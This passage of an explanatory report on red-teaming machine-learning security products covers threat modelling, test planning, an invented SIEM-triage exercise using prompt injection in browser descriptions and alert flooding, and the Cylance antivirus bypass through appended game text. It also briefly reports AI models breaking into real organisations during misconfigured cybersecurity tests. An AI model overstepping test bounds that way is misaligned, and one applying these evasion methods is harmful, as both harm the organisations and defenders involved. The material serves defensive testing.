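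- Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. The writer of the note could add words but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. The note must still list its three original colours, and malware must still do what its author intended. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so the researchers define this through a set of tests.
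- Robustness to preprocessing means that the edit survives whatever the product does to the object before the model receives it. If the filter cut every note to its first three words, "gold" and "pink" would disappear. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware detection for this reason, because a check for unused permissions could remove what it added.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. "Gold" passes in a list of colours, but a string of random letters might not. This matters most when triage sends the item to an analyst.

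Two mathematical results follow from these constraints. First, a successful attack on the real object requires a successful feature-space attack within Ω, so if no permitted change to the feature values would change the decision, no permitted edit to the file will either. Second, a successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce every permitted change in the feature values exactly. This condition nearly holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but it rarely holds for software. A tester can therefore use a feature-space attack to find candidates, but has to build the file before claiming an evasion. A failed search does not rule out an evasion, since the search may have missed a solution or used an Ω that was too strict.

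The constraints don't necessarily stop an attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack on DREBIN, a research classifier for Android malware, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their program added code from harmless apps to malicious ones that the classifier had detected. Every app it managed to build evaded the classifier, usually after less than 100 seconds of editing. Faults in a tool the program relied on kept it from building about 10% to 27% of the apps, depending on the setting.

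A hardened version of DREBIN forced the attackers to change more features, but this made little difference to how unusual the finished apps looked, and they still evaded it. Counting altered features therefore overstated the protection. The attack assumed perfect knowledge of the classifier, which was tested alone, so it doesn't show that these apps would get past a product. The researchers checked only that the altered apps installed and started, and relied on their method of inserting code to preserve the malicious behaviour.

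### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many attacks in the research literature use gradients. A model's gradient shows which small changes to the input would lower the model's score fastest, and calculating it requires a copy of the model or a substitute. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly rely on simpler methods that need fewer resources, and that research has moved away from these methods. They reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. One in five tested a real system. Of the 88 papers, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% ran experiments on images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

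The paper's main field evidence comes from the commercial phishing detector mentioned above, which uses several image classifiers to check features such as logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of webpages and marked as "uncertain" 9,174 pages that imitated the most frequently targeted sites. Two of the researchers searched these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. They then worked out what had probably confused the detector.

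The attackers used simple tricks. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of all 100 pages so that others can check their judgement.

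Microsoft's red team cites this study to support its advice and says the 100 pages evaded the classifier. That goes a little too far, because the detector was unsure about these pages and the product sent them to people. The way the researchers chose the pages also limits what the study can show about attackers' use of gradients. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the "uncertain" pile they studied. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. The study shows that simple tricks are common and have some success, but it doesn't rule out sophisticated ones.

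Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also found that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They note that gradient methods need a lot of computing power and usually require full access to a model, which most commercial systems don't give. In one operation, their team combined several handwritten prompt injections to learn about a system's internal functions, generate a script that used those functions, and extract private user data.

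The case against gradients looks even stronger in network intrusion detection, where systems monitor traffic for signs of attack and outsiders normally can't query them or see their verdicts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical here for that reason, and because the features depend heavily on one another. An attacker who sends more packets will usually also change the number of bytes and the length of the connection, which are side effects of the kind Pierazzi and colleagues describe. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a broader claim in its title, and criticises earlier studies of practicality for ignoring how modern models change over time.

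The two papers do not quite agree. The 2026 paper regards simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as practical and very easy to produce, so it objects to gradient attacks, not to evasion in general. It also uses this objection to support its own proposal to do without expensive defences against gradient attacks. Both papers cite work led by Apruzzese for the claim that no attackers are known to use gradients, so they are not independent evidence for it. The phishing study found that such an attacker would be difficult to detect anyway.

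Google has publicly released the file-type model used in Gmail's attachment scanner, so the argument that attackers lack access doesn't hold there. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to attack this model. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, they argue that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best one each time. In their attack, the gradient identified the important positions in a file so well that testing many more candidates at each step brought little improvement. An attacker without gradients would probably need more attempts, but these take little effort for anyone who has a copy of the model.

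Attackers' access to a model, or a close substitute, matters more than whether they compute gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritizing simple techniques and attacks on the whole system, which is sensible for most products. If a component is public, or an attacker can extract it from a product on sale, a gradient attack is also worth running because it can quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker could find by trial and error.

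### Writing the threat model down

Microsoft's red team describes each attack by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. Where possible, it matches the techniques to two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for conventional attacks and MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI. The actor may also be an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident. The table applies the scheme to an imaginary assistant that triages emails reported as phishing.

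| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete product under test | The assistant, the email filter in front of it, its permission to close alerts, and the rule that sends uncertain cases to an analyst |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A criminal outside the company who wants employees' passwords |
| Techniques | The methods of attack | An indirect prompt injection in a phishing email |
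| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The language model doesn't reliably separate evidence from instructions, and nobody checks closed alerts |
| Impact | The resulting harm | The alert closes, the email stays in the inbox, and an employee enters a password on a fake page |

The scheme has no separate entries for knowledge, access or cost, so the testers should add them. In this example, the criminal might know nothing about the model or its instructions but be able to buy a subscription and read the assistant's explanations of its verdicts. The cost would be the subscription and perhaps a few days' work. If the vendor sells only to companies it has vetted, the criminal might have to attack without rehearsing, so the testers should try that version too.

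Pierazzi and colleagues' constraints for files can be adapted to this email. The criminal controls almost everything in it except some of the headers. The email must still persuade an employee to click, which corresponds to preserved semantics. The injected text must survive any conversion or shortening before the language model reads it. It must also go unnoticed by the employee, and by the analyst if the assistant passes the case on. A test that pastes the same text straight into the model would check none of these conditions.

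Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the impact and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Here, the criminal needs the email to stay in the inbox, and misleading the language model is only one way to achieve that. Another might be to attach a file that the parser can't open, if the product lets through emails it can't check. Testers can also rule out some techniques. Small language models often can't read encoded text that larger ones understand, so hiding instructions that way probably wouldn't work against an assistant built on a small model.

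## Planning and running a test

Once a team has written down its threat model, it has to turn it into a plan of work. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that the red-teaming exercises it took part in typically had four steps but followed no single formula. *AI security testing*, by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a more detailed procedure with eight steps, from setting objectives to retesting after repairs.

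### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft's red team starts from the harm it wants to test for. In a security product, the testers can then trace the harm back through the action that causes it, the rule or person that triggers that action, the model output that the rule depends on, and the material the model reads. An attacker might interfere at any of these points. If the harm is a closed alert, the cause may be a model that labeled it harmless, a time limit that expired, or a tired analyst who closed fifty alerts at once.

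The testers need a map of the product that shows every field an attacker can write to, directly or indirectly, and every place where a model's output changes what happens next. For example, a sign-in log records whatever user name someone typed, even if no such user exists, and an assistant may read that log days later. Verdicts and scores are the most obvious outputs to include. If an assistant writes its own log searches, those belong on the map too, because each search determines what evidence it retrieves next. So does its written explanation, which may sway the analyst who reads it.

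OWASP recommends testing some of these points without the model. If an assistant can disconnect a server, testers should send that command directly to the software that checks permissions. A prompt injection may override a restriction that exists only in the model's instructions. Human approval needs testing too, because urgent wording or a long run of requests may lead people to approve something they would normally refuse.

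### Permission, scope and stopping rules

The owners of the product and the data should give written permission before testing starts. A cloud customer can't give all the permission needed, because the vendor owns the servers and other customers may share them. The agreement should list the systems and accounts the testers may use, the actions they may take, and who can stop the test. CSET notes that the threat model also determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a failure.

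Automated attackers also need containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Testers should check every path to the internet before the test, watch the logs during it, and tell any AI agent which systems are out of bounds.

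A test needs one rule for stopping in an emergency and another for finishing. The emergency rule might apply when real customer data appears or traffic leaves the test network. The finishing rule might set a number of days and a minimum effort for each part of the map. Otherwise, testers tend to stay where they are succeeding. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that some testers with limited time kept attacking the same area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. A finishing rule also makes a negative result more meaningful, since finding nothing in two weeks is stronger evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon.

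OWASP advises teams to set minimum coverage in advance and to report whatever they did not test as a finding.

### Where to run the test

| Environment | What it can show | What it can't show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component alone | How the model responds to thousands of variations | Whether the input would reach the model intact, or whether its answer would cause any harm | Results can be too high or too low |
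| A replica of the product | The whole path from the attacker's input to the harm, as many times as necessary | How real traffic and busy staff would affect the result | It may differ from the real product |
| The live service | What happens with the real settings, data and people | Reliable rates for rare or destructive outcomes | It can harm customers, and the defence may change during the test |

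A replica of the production system is the best compromise for most findings about language models. OWASP tells testers to send attacks through the product's own interface so that they pass through its filters, and to match the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration used in production. An indirect prompt injection should enter by the same route as real untrusted material, which may require a special test interface.

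The quality of a replica depends on who builds it. A vendor can copy its own product, but an outsider has to work from public information, as Ponte and colleagues did with OBELISK. A result from an outsider's replica shows that a type of design has a weakness, but someone still has to check whether a particular product shares it.

Testing the live service means testers don't have to guess how it behaves, but it makes attempts harder to repeat. Once a filter like Microsoft's adds a file's hash to its shared list, a second attempt with the same file faces a different defence. A sensible sequence is to look for promising attacks on the component, confirm them in a replica and, if the owner agrees, try a few harmless versions on the live service. An attack that fails on the component alone can still be worth trying on the product, where it may get past another stage.

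### Running the attacks

The first run should test the product without attacking its AI component. OWASP advises testers to confirm that the product's controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise they can't tell whether an attacker defeated a control or it never worked. For a triage assistant, this means measuring how often it dismisses real threats when nobody is trying to mislead it.

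People and software do different parts of the testing. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates variations of a prompt, runs multi-step attacks and scores the responses. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, PyRIT helps the team test more broadly and estimate how often a failure occurs. The team still relies on people to set priorities and design attacks that combine several weaknesses.

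CSET surveyed 23 tools for red-teaming and related evaluations. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a ready-made set of tests. Others, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, provide a framework that teams use to write their own. A ready-made set is convenient for a first pass, but an adaptive attacker would soon try attacks it doesn't cover.

More than half of the tools used generative AI to score the results. CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable these scores were, and it found no tool with built-in support for human scoring. Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider language models less reliable as judges in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. Testers of security products can often avoid this problem because a successful attack leaves a record, such as a file in an inbox. Checking for that record is better than asking another model whether the attack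 seems to have worked.

Testers must also confirm that an altered sample still does its job. For malware, they can run the original and the altered file on identical isolated machines and compare what each one does, such as which files it changes and which servers it contacts. The altered file may start and then do nothing harmful, so checking that it starts is not enough. Matching behaviour is good evidence but not proof, because a program may act differently on another machine. In a phishing email, the link must still open. When an attacker hides text in a log entry, the intrusion that produced the entry must still succeed.

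The team should record the date, model version, prompts, thresholds and signature updates for every run, and keep the full logs. An overall success rate is useful for comparison, but it hides differences between individual attempts, and nobody can check it without the logs.

### An invented exercise

Suppose a wholesaler plans to use an AI assistant to triage the alerts in its SIEM. For each alert, the assistant searches the logs and returns a verdict, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and an explanation. The company's rule closes an alert if the verdict is "harmless" and the score is at least 90. Each day, an analyst reviews a random 2% of the closed alerts.

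The company chooses the harm it most wants to avoid: an intruder signs in with a stolen password, the SIEM raises an alert, and nobody opens it within 24 hours. The testers play an outsider who has such a password and has practised on their own subscription to the assistant. They identify four routes to that harm.

| What the attacker can write or cause | Where it ends up | What it could change |
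|---|---|---|
| The user name typed at the sign-in page | The alert's title | The verdict |
| The browser description sent with each web request | Logs that the assistant searches | The verdict and later searches |
| A message to the help desk | Tickets that the assistant reads for background | The verdict |
| Hundreds of failed sign-ins | The queue of alerts | Whether the assistant answers in time |

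Two testers and an analyst get ten working days on a replica containing a week of company logs with the names replaced. The replica uses the vendor's hosted model, so the vendor also gives written permission. Real accounts and the vendor's other systems are out of bounds. The team will stop immediately if any traffic other than calls to the model leaves the replica. It must spend at least a day on each route it can test, and move on once it has measured a success.

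The testers begin with 60 sign-ins that use stolen passwords and ordinary browser descriptions. The company's rule closes three of the resulting alerts, and the analyst's random review catches none of the three. The harm occurs in 5% of cases without any attempt to mislead the assistant.

The first route fails because the sign-in page shortens user names, which cuts off most of the injected instruction. The same instruction works when a tester pastes it directly into the model.

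The browser description works better. A handwritten injection gets the alert closed in two of five tries. The testers then use software to generate 200 variations and try the most successful one, unchanged, on 60 new sign-ins. The server rejects four of the altered requests, so the intruder never gets in. Of the other 56 alerts, the model labels 34 harmless, but 13 of these verdicts have a confidence below 90 and go to an analyst. The rule closes the remaining 21, and the random review catches one of them.

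The attack success rate is therefore 20 out of 60, or 33%. Looking only at the model's verdicts on the 56 alerts would have given 61%.

The last route exploits a timeout and needs no injection. The product closes any alert the assistant hasn't answered within ten minutes, so it fails open. The testers flood the queue with failed sign-ins and then use the stolen password. In six of ten tries, the alert about the real intrusion closes unread. A team that had tested only the language model would have missed this.

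The testers can't try the help-desk route because the replica has no ticket system, and they list it in their report as untested. For each finding, the report gives the versions and settings, the steps to reproduce it, the logs and the result without an attack. The exact injected text goes in a restricted annex. The report classifies the browser attack as "LLM Prompt Injection", its name in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. It also notes that the testers could see the assistant's verdicts as they worked, so an attacker without a subscription might be less successful.

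The product team needs an attack's success rate as well as the steps to reproduce it. An attack that works a third of the time has about a 13% chance of failing five times in a row, so a developer who tries it five times might wrongly conclude that the problem is gone. The product team is responsible for choosing the repair. At Microsoft, too, the red team identifies risks and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

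### Part of ordinary software testing

Much of this procedure would be familiar to anyone who tests software. In 2024, two officials at CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argued that it should be. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, treat red-teaming as one part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI, which they in turn place within the TEVV of software in general. They respond to three supposed differences between AI and other software:

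- Some people regard safety risks as peculiar to AI. But software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s.
- AI systems need testing for reliability in unfamiliar conditions. So does the software in a car's automatic brakes, which must cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians.
- AI systems are unpredictable, and small changes can have large effects. The same is true of conventional software: in 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control by changing a byte or so of network input.

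The third comparison is the weakest because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs. A flaw like the one in NGINX may be surprising, but the same input will often trigger it again. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that conventional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible and easier to explain. Spring and Bawa acknowledge that AI requires some adaptation, and running each test many times is a modest change. A more practical problem is that they define red-teaming as a third-party evaluation, which would seem to exclude Microsoft's in-house team.

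Their main recommendation still makes sense for security products. A company that already has a process for recording, ranking and fixing software flaws can use it for the wholesaler's two findings. A separate process for AI might cover the prompt injection but not the ten-minute limit.

Later drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) take a similar approach. One outline (NIST, 2026) applies the agency's general catalogue of security controls to predictive AI, which includes malware classifiers. It proposes controls such as threat modelling, penetration testing, separate test environments and procedures for failing safely. Its two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so developers of security products would have to adapt it.

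NIST had planned to publish a full draft by mid-2026. In late October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the outline and an earlier concept paper. NIST had renamed the page because an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's objectives. An earlier NIST pilot (2025) used model testing, red-teaming and field testing as separate sources of evidence.

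OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's runtime behaviour. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a newer manual that divides the work into eight phases.

### Is it security theater?

Feffer and colleagues doubt that the label "red-teaming" provides much assurance. They examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or what the testers should report. In some exercises, people spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while others lasted six or seven months. All six exercises found problems, but only three disclosed specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model.

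The researchers conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They don't reject the practice, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version they tested, whether their resources matched a real attacker's, and whether someone else could repeat the work.

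A stated threat model and a stopping rule answer part of the objection. The wholesaler's report states which attacker the team imitated, which harm it looked for, how long it worked and which route it left out, so a reader can tell what a negative result would have covered. One of the researchers' questions remains open because the company never decided in advance how much risk it would accept. Managers could therefore declare a 33% success rate tolerable after seeing it.

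Part of the researchers' criticism also applies less to security products. The six exercises tested general-purpose chatbots and language models, and 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with risks that people may define differently, such as hate speech. Few people would dispute that a security product has failed if it closes an alert about a real intruder before anyone reads it.

Better planning does little to change incentives. Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal team may never recommend stopping a release, because doing so would conflict with its employer's interests, and that an outside team usually has no power to stop one. A vendor can also choose a narrow threat model, pass the test and advertise that a red team has examined its product. Customers can guard against this by asking to see the threat model and the list of what the team did not test.

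## Malware classifiers in antivirus products

In 2019, two researchers bought a copy of CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product whose maker relied heavily on machine learning. Within about a week, they could make it accept most of the malware they tried. The case is unusually well documented because the researchers, the vendor and a public vulnerability centre all published accounts of it.

### From a program to a score

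Most research on malware classifiers concerns Windows programs, which use a format called Portable Executable. Each file begins with headers that tell Windows how to load it, followed by sections that hold the code and data. A static classifier analyzes the file without running it. A parser reads the file's structure, and other code turns the parsed data into features.

EMBER, a dataset and classifier published in 2018, has become a standard in this research. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, list its features, which include:

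- the size of the file and the number of functions it imports from elsewhere
- header fields, such as the type of machine the program runs on
- the name, size and randomness of each section
- how often each byte value occurs
- statistics on strings, which are runs of readable text, such as their average length and how many contain web addresses

EMBER's classifier feeds these numbers to a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and combines their outputs into a score between 0 and 1. Its creators reported that the original version caught more than 92.99% of malicious files with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

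Cylance used a neural network. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the account by the researchers who took the product apart, its software reduced each program to 7,000 features and then multiplied them by three matrices in turn. If *x* is the list of features, the calculation was roughly

*h*₁ = *g*(*Ax*), *h*₂ = *g*(*Bh*₁), *s* = *g*(*Ch*₂)

Matrix *A* turns the 7,000 features into 256 numbers, *B* turns those into another 256, and *C* produces a single score. The network applies the nonlinear function *g* to each result, which lets it represent more than a weighted sum. The score ran from −1 to 1, and the product's log showed it multiplied by 1,000. Unlike with the scores described so far, a high score meant the file looked harmless.

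This scoring method gives signs of malice no priority, so features typical of harmless programs can outweigh everything else in the file if they raise the score enough. Some features are also much easier to change than others. Removing a section can break a program, but adding text that the program never uses usually doesn't affect how it runs.

### What surrounds the classifier

Antivirus products usually combine signatures with an allow-list, a list of hashes of known harmless programs. Ponte and colleagues describe allow-lists as essential for limiting false alarms, which can lose a vendor money and damage its reputation. False alarms also harm the makers of the blocked software. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered harmless programs so that classifiers would flag them, and found this about as easy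 as disguising malware.

An allow-list of hashes is hard to abuse because changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. For the same reason, the list stops matching a harmless program as soon as its maker releases an update, so a vendor may want exceptions that also cover similar files.

Cylance had a mechanism of this kind. After the main model had scored a file, the product compared the file with a few dozen reference points, called centroids, each of which stood for a family of programs. The comparison used the ordinary Euclidean distance between the file's adjusted features, *u*, and the centroid, *c*:

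*d*(*u*, *c*) = √Σ(*uᵢ* − *cᵢ*)²

If the distance was below a threshold, the product treated the file as a member of the family, and the family's label, harmless or malicious, overrode the model's score. Skylight speculated that Cylance added this override because it had found errors in the main model and needed a quicker fix than retraining.

Behavioural monitoring starts once a program is running on the customer's computer. It can catch malware that showed no harmful behaviour in a sandbox. Ponte and colleagues note that sandboxes stop each program after a limited time, and that some malware detects them and delays its harmful actions. Monitoring has no such time limit, but it raises an alarm only after the program has started.

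### The Cylance case

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber wanted to test what they called "pure AI" antivirus. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said they chose Cylance because it was well known and easy to download, while Symantec and Trend Micro relied less on machine learning and CrowdStrike's product was harder to obtain. Having bought the product, the researchers could test as many files as they liked and read the score for each.

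Their first idea was to make malware resemble a program on the exception list. They soon gave this up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. But the list also showed which programs had given Cylance trouble, including a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had later retrained its main model to accept the game, and that the model might now give too much weight to the text inside the game.

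The researchers raised the scores of malicious files by adding text from the game, without rewriting any of the malware's code. Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, went from −852 to 999, almost the best possible score. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reported that WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1,000 to 545.

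The exception list was therefore a weakness mainly because the researchers learned from it where to look. By their account, the main model itself misclassified the altered files, which did not pass as members of the game's family. Some press reports blurred this point, including SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, which attributed the model's bias to the exceptions themselves. Skylight's guess that retraining caused the bias remains unconfirmed, but Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of what the model had learned from harmless files.

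The exceptions and the bias probably both came from Cylance's effort to stop false alarms on games. A red team that can see a product's exceptions should treat them as a list of cases the model has already gotten wrong.

### How often did it work?

The published success rates range from 50% to 100%.

| Who gave the figure | Files | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight | Ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 | 100% |
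| Vice, reporting Skylight's tests | 384 malicious files from online collections | About 84% |
| Skylight | The same 384, with a stronger version of the change | 88.54% |
| CERT/CC, repeating a reported figure | The malicious files tested | About 85% |
| Cylance, as quoted by CERT/CC | Its own internal tests | 50% |

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which had US government sponsorship, publishes notes on software vulnerabilities. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) does not specify which files Cylance used or what Cylance counted as a success, so the note's 50% can't be reconciled with Skylight's figures. The two companies may have tested different malware. According to the note, an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

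Skylight's percentages measure verdicts on files, not infections. The researchers also ran altered malware on virtual machines with CylancePROTECT active to see whether its other defences would react, and the product did not stop the malware. This result matters more to a customer, but neither Skylight nor Vice says how many files the researchers ran.

### Was the bypass "universal"?

Skylight called its method a "universal bypass" because the same simple change worked on almost any malicious program. BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, replied that the method was not universal and got past only one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". It pointed to the product's other defences, such as script controls and memory protection, and to its separate EDR product.

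The two sides partly meant different things by the word. Skylight meant that the attack did not have to be tailored to each file, which is mostly right, although the product still detected 44 of the 384 files. BlackBerry meant that other parts of its products could still stop the malware. The virtual-machine tests count against BlackBerry's argument, at least for the files Skylight ran, but they did not include the EDR product. Neither side showed that the method worked on other vendors' software. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that its success there would depend on how much weight a product gave its model, and that a different product would probably need a different attack.

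Permeh told Vice that CylancePROTECT contained signatures and fixed rules, but that the machine-learning model took precedence over them. An extra layer offers little protection if the model can overrule it, so a red team should find out which result the product uses when its components give conflicting ones.

### Disclosure and repair

Security researchers usually give a vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish it, but Skylight published its bypass on 18 July 2019 without contacting Cylance first. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called this "completely irresponsible". Ashkenazy and Zini answered that they did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability, and they initially withheld the name of the game. CERT/CC nevertheless gave it a vulnerability number, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed users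 to CERT/CC's note in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

BlackBerry announced a fix three days after the disclosure. It had three parts:

- The parser gained controls to detect tampering with features before they could affect the score.
- The company strengthened the model to notice when certain features had a disproportionate influence.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

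Ashkenazy had expected a real repair to take longer. He told Vice that the model favoured games for a reason, so retraining it without bringing the false alarms back "can't be that simple". He told SearchSecurity that a quick block on the known text would be easy to defeat, and that Cylance would need to rely much less on strings. The published fix went further than blocking the known text, but BlackBerry released no figures for its effect on false alarms.

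In September, BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reported a retest by SE Labs, a company that evaluates security products. SE Labs altered several kinds of common malware, using Skylight's technique and others, and the updated product detected every variation. This is some evidence that the fix worked, though BlackBerry requested the test and its summary omits the number of files SE Labs used.

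That same month, Skylight said the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not verify Cylance's claim to have fixed the business edition. It also published the name of the game and the text it had used. This is harder to defend than its original publication, because Skylight believed home users were still exposed.

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the known text and make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It reasoned by analogy with neural networks that recognise faces or road scenes, which researchers had already deceived. It acknowledged knowing of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would restrict attackers more than images do. The 2019 Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues suggests that such restrictions don't always help much, though it targeted a research classifier.

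CERT/CC advised customers to add detection elsewhere, such as on the email server, and told developers to keep signatures and rules alongside their models. Skylight recommended a similar combination.

### From research models to commercial products

Skylight attacked the model inside a commercial product. Most researchers attack a public model instead, and some then test the resulting files on commercial products. Ponte and colleagues observe that, until recently, such testing was the only available way to assess how well a complete Windows malware detector withstands these attacks. This method depends on whether an attack transfers from the public model to the product.

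Earlier studies reported very different evasion rates. Košťál and Jureček summarise several generators, tools that automatically alter malware until a classifier accepts it. One generator, AMG, evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time but commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average. Making the same kinds of edits at random worked better on the commercial products, evading them 11.65% of the time. MAB-Malware reportedly evaded commercial products 32% to 48% of the time, and MalwareTotal reportedly evaded two of them 92.63% and 98.52% of the time. EMBER, the predecessor of *EMBER2024*, was a common target in these studies, but the commercial products, files and dates varied, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

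In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček released a much larger collection. They ran five generators in six configurations on two sets of real malware, one sorted by family and the other by type, such as spyware.

| | Sorted by family | Sorted by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Originals that EMBER detected | 18,750 (42.1%) | 25,204 (73.4%) |
| Of these, files with an altered version that evaded EMBER | 18,441 (98.35%) | 23,239 (92.20%) |

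These evasion rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected the files. When several generators produced a version of the same file, the researchers chose among them mainly by EMBER score. The 98.35% is therefore the success rate for the best available version of each file, and no single generator achieved it. EMBER was also a weak classifier, as it missed more than half of the first set before anyone altered the files.

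The newer classifier released with *EMBER2024* detected 97.6% of the original files in the first set, and the generators had much less success against it. Its detection rate is 94.48% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but falls substantially on a set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine on VirusTotal initially missed.

Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the altered malware still worked. The generators are supposed to preserve its behaviour, but the researchers acknowledge that these tools sometimes produce broken files. They removed the files where one generator, Pesidious, had occasionally returned its input unchanged or produced the same output for different inputs. Some of the remaining files may no longer run, and a detector that passes those hasn't missed a threat.

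### What the commercial products did

The researchers also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which ran about 70 antivirus engines at the time. They looked separately at ten products that the testing institute AV-TEST had rated highly. Most of the ten resisted the attacks well, but a few were less resilient. Some engines outside the ten were highly vulnerable, and files from most of the generators evaded them fairly consistently. The paper charts these results without naming the vendors and gives no overall evasion rate for the ten, so their results can't be compared directly with EMBER's 98.35%.

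The comparison also favours the products because the researchers chose the files for their ability to evade EMBER. Generators aimed at EMBER transferred poorly to leading products, while those aimed at other classifiers generally transferred better. The researchers suspect that this selection also explains why the ten products did especially well on the second set, since some individual generators had considerably reduced detection by certain products.

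An engine on VirusTotal may also behave differently from the product a customer installs. VirusTotal says vendors often configure their engines specially for the service, with more aggressive rules or signatures still under test. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* adds that the service runs command-line versions, which may lack the desktop product's behavioural analysis, and that it wasn't designed for comparisons. The special configuration can make a product look stronger than it is, and the lack of behavioural analysis can make it look weaker.

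Leading products may resist altered malware because they have more layers than EMBER and their vendors can train on such samples. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* claims that the company generates large numbers of adversarial samples for training and that they significantly improve detection, though CrowdStrike is describing its own product. Košťál and Jureček found that correctly labelled adversarial samples also improved their own classifiers, but mislabelled ones did serious damage.

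Two papers from September 2026 suggest that the choice of target matters more than how sophisticated the attack is. *PhantomCall* (2026) used three commercial engines to scan 5,029 programs that had been altered to evade research classifiers, and 14% to 18% got past each engine. For a second attack of a similar type, the figure was 15% to 16%. *PhantomCall* concludes that limited transfer is a fundamental property of such attacks, but two methods and three engines are little evidence for so broad a claim.

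Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, attacked 11 commercial antivirus products directly. They tailored an attack to each one, using only its verdicts, and evaded the products 83.78% of the time on average. General-purpose methods did poorly against the same products. The two papers used different files and engines, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with what CAISI's staff saw when they developed new attacks against a particular AI agent.

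Yang and colleagues also found that most detections depended on a few small, fixed patterns in the file, much like signatures. Another possible explanation for the 2026 dataset's results is therefore that signatures caught files that fooled the products' own classifiers, as they caught some of the altered files in *SLIFER*. An attacker who studies the product can target the signature instead of the classifier. The experiment covered only static scanning, so an installed product might still have stopped some of the malware once it ran.

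## A routing model as the weak point: Gmail's attachment scanner

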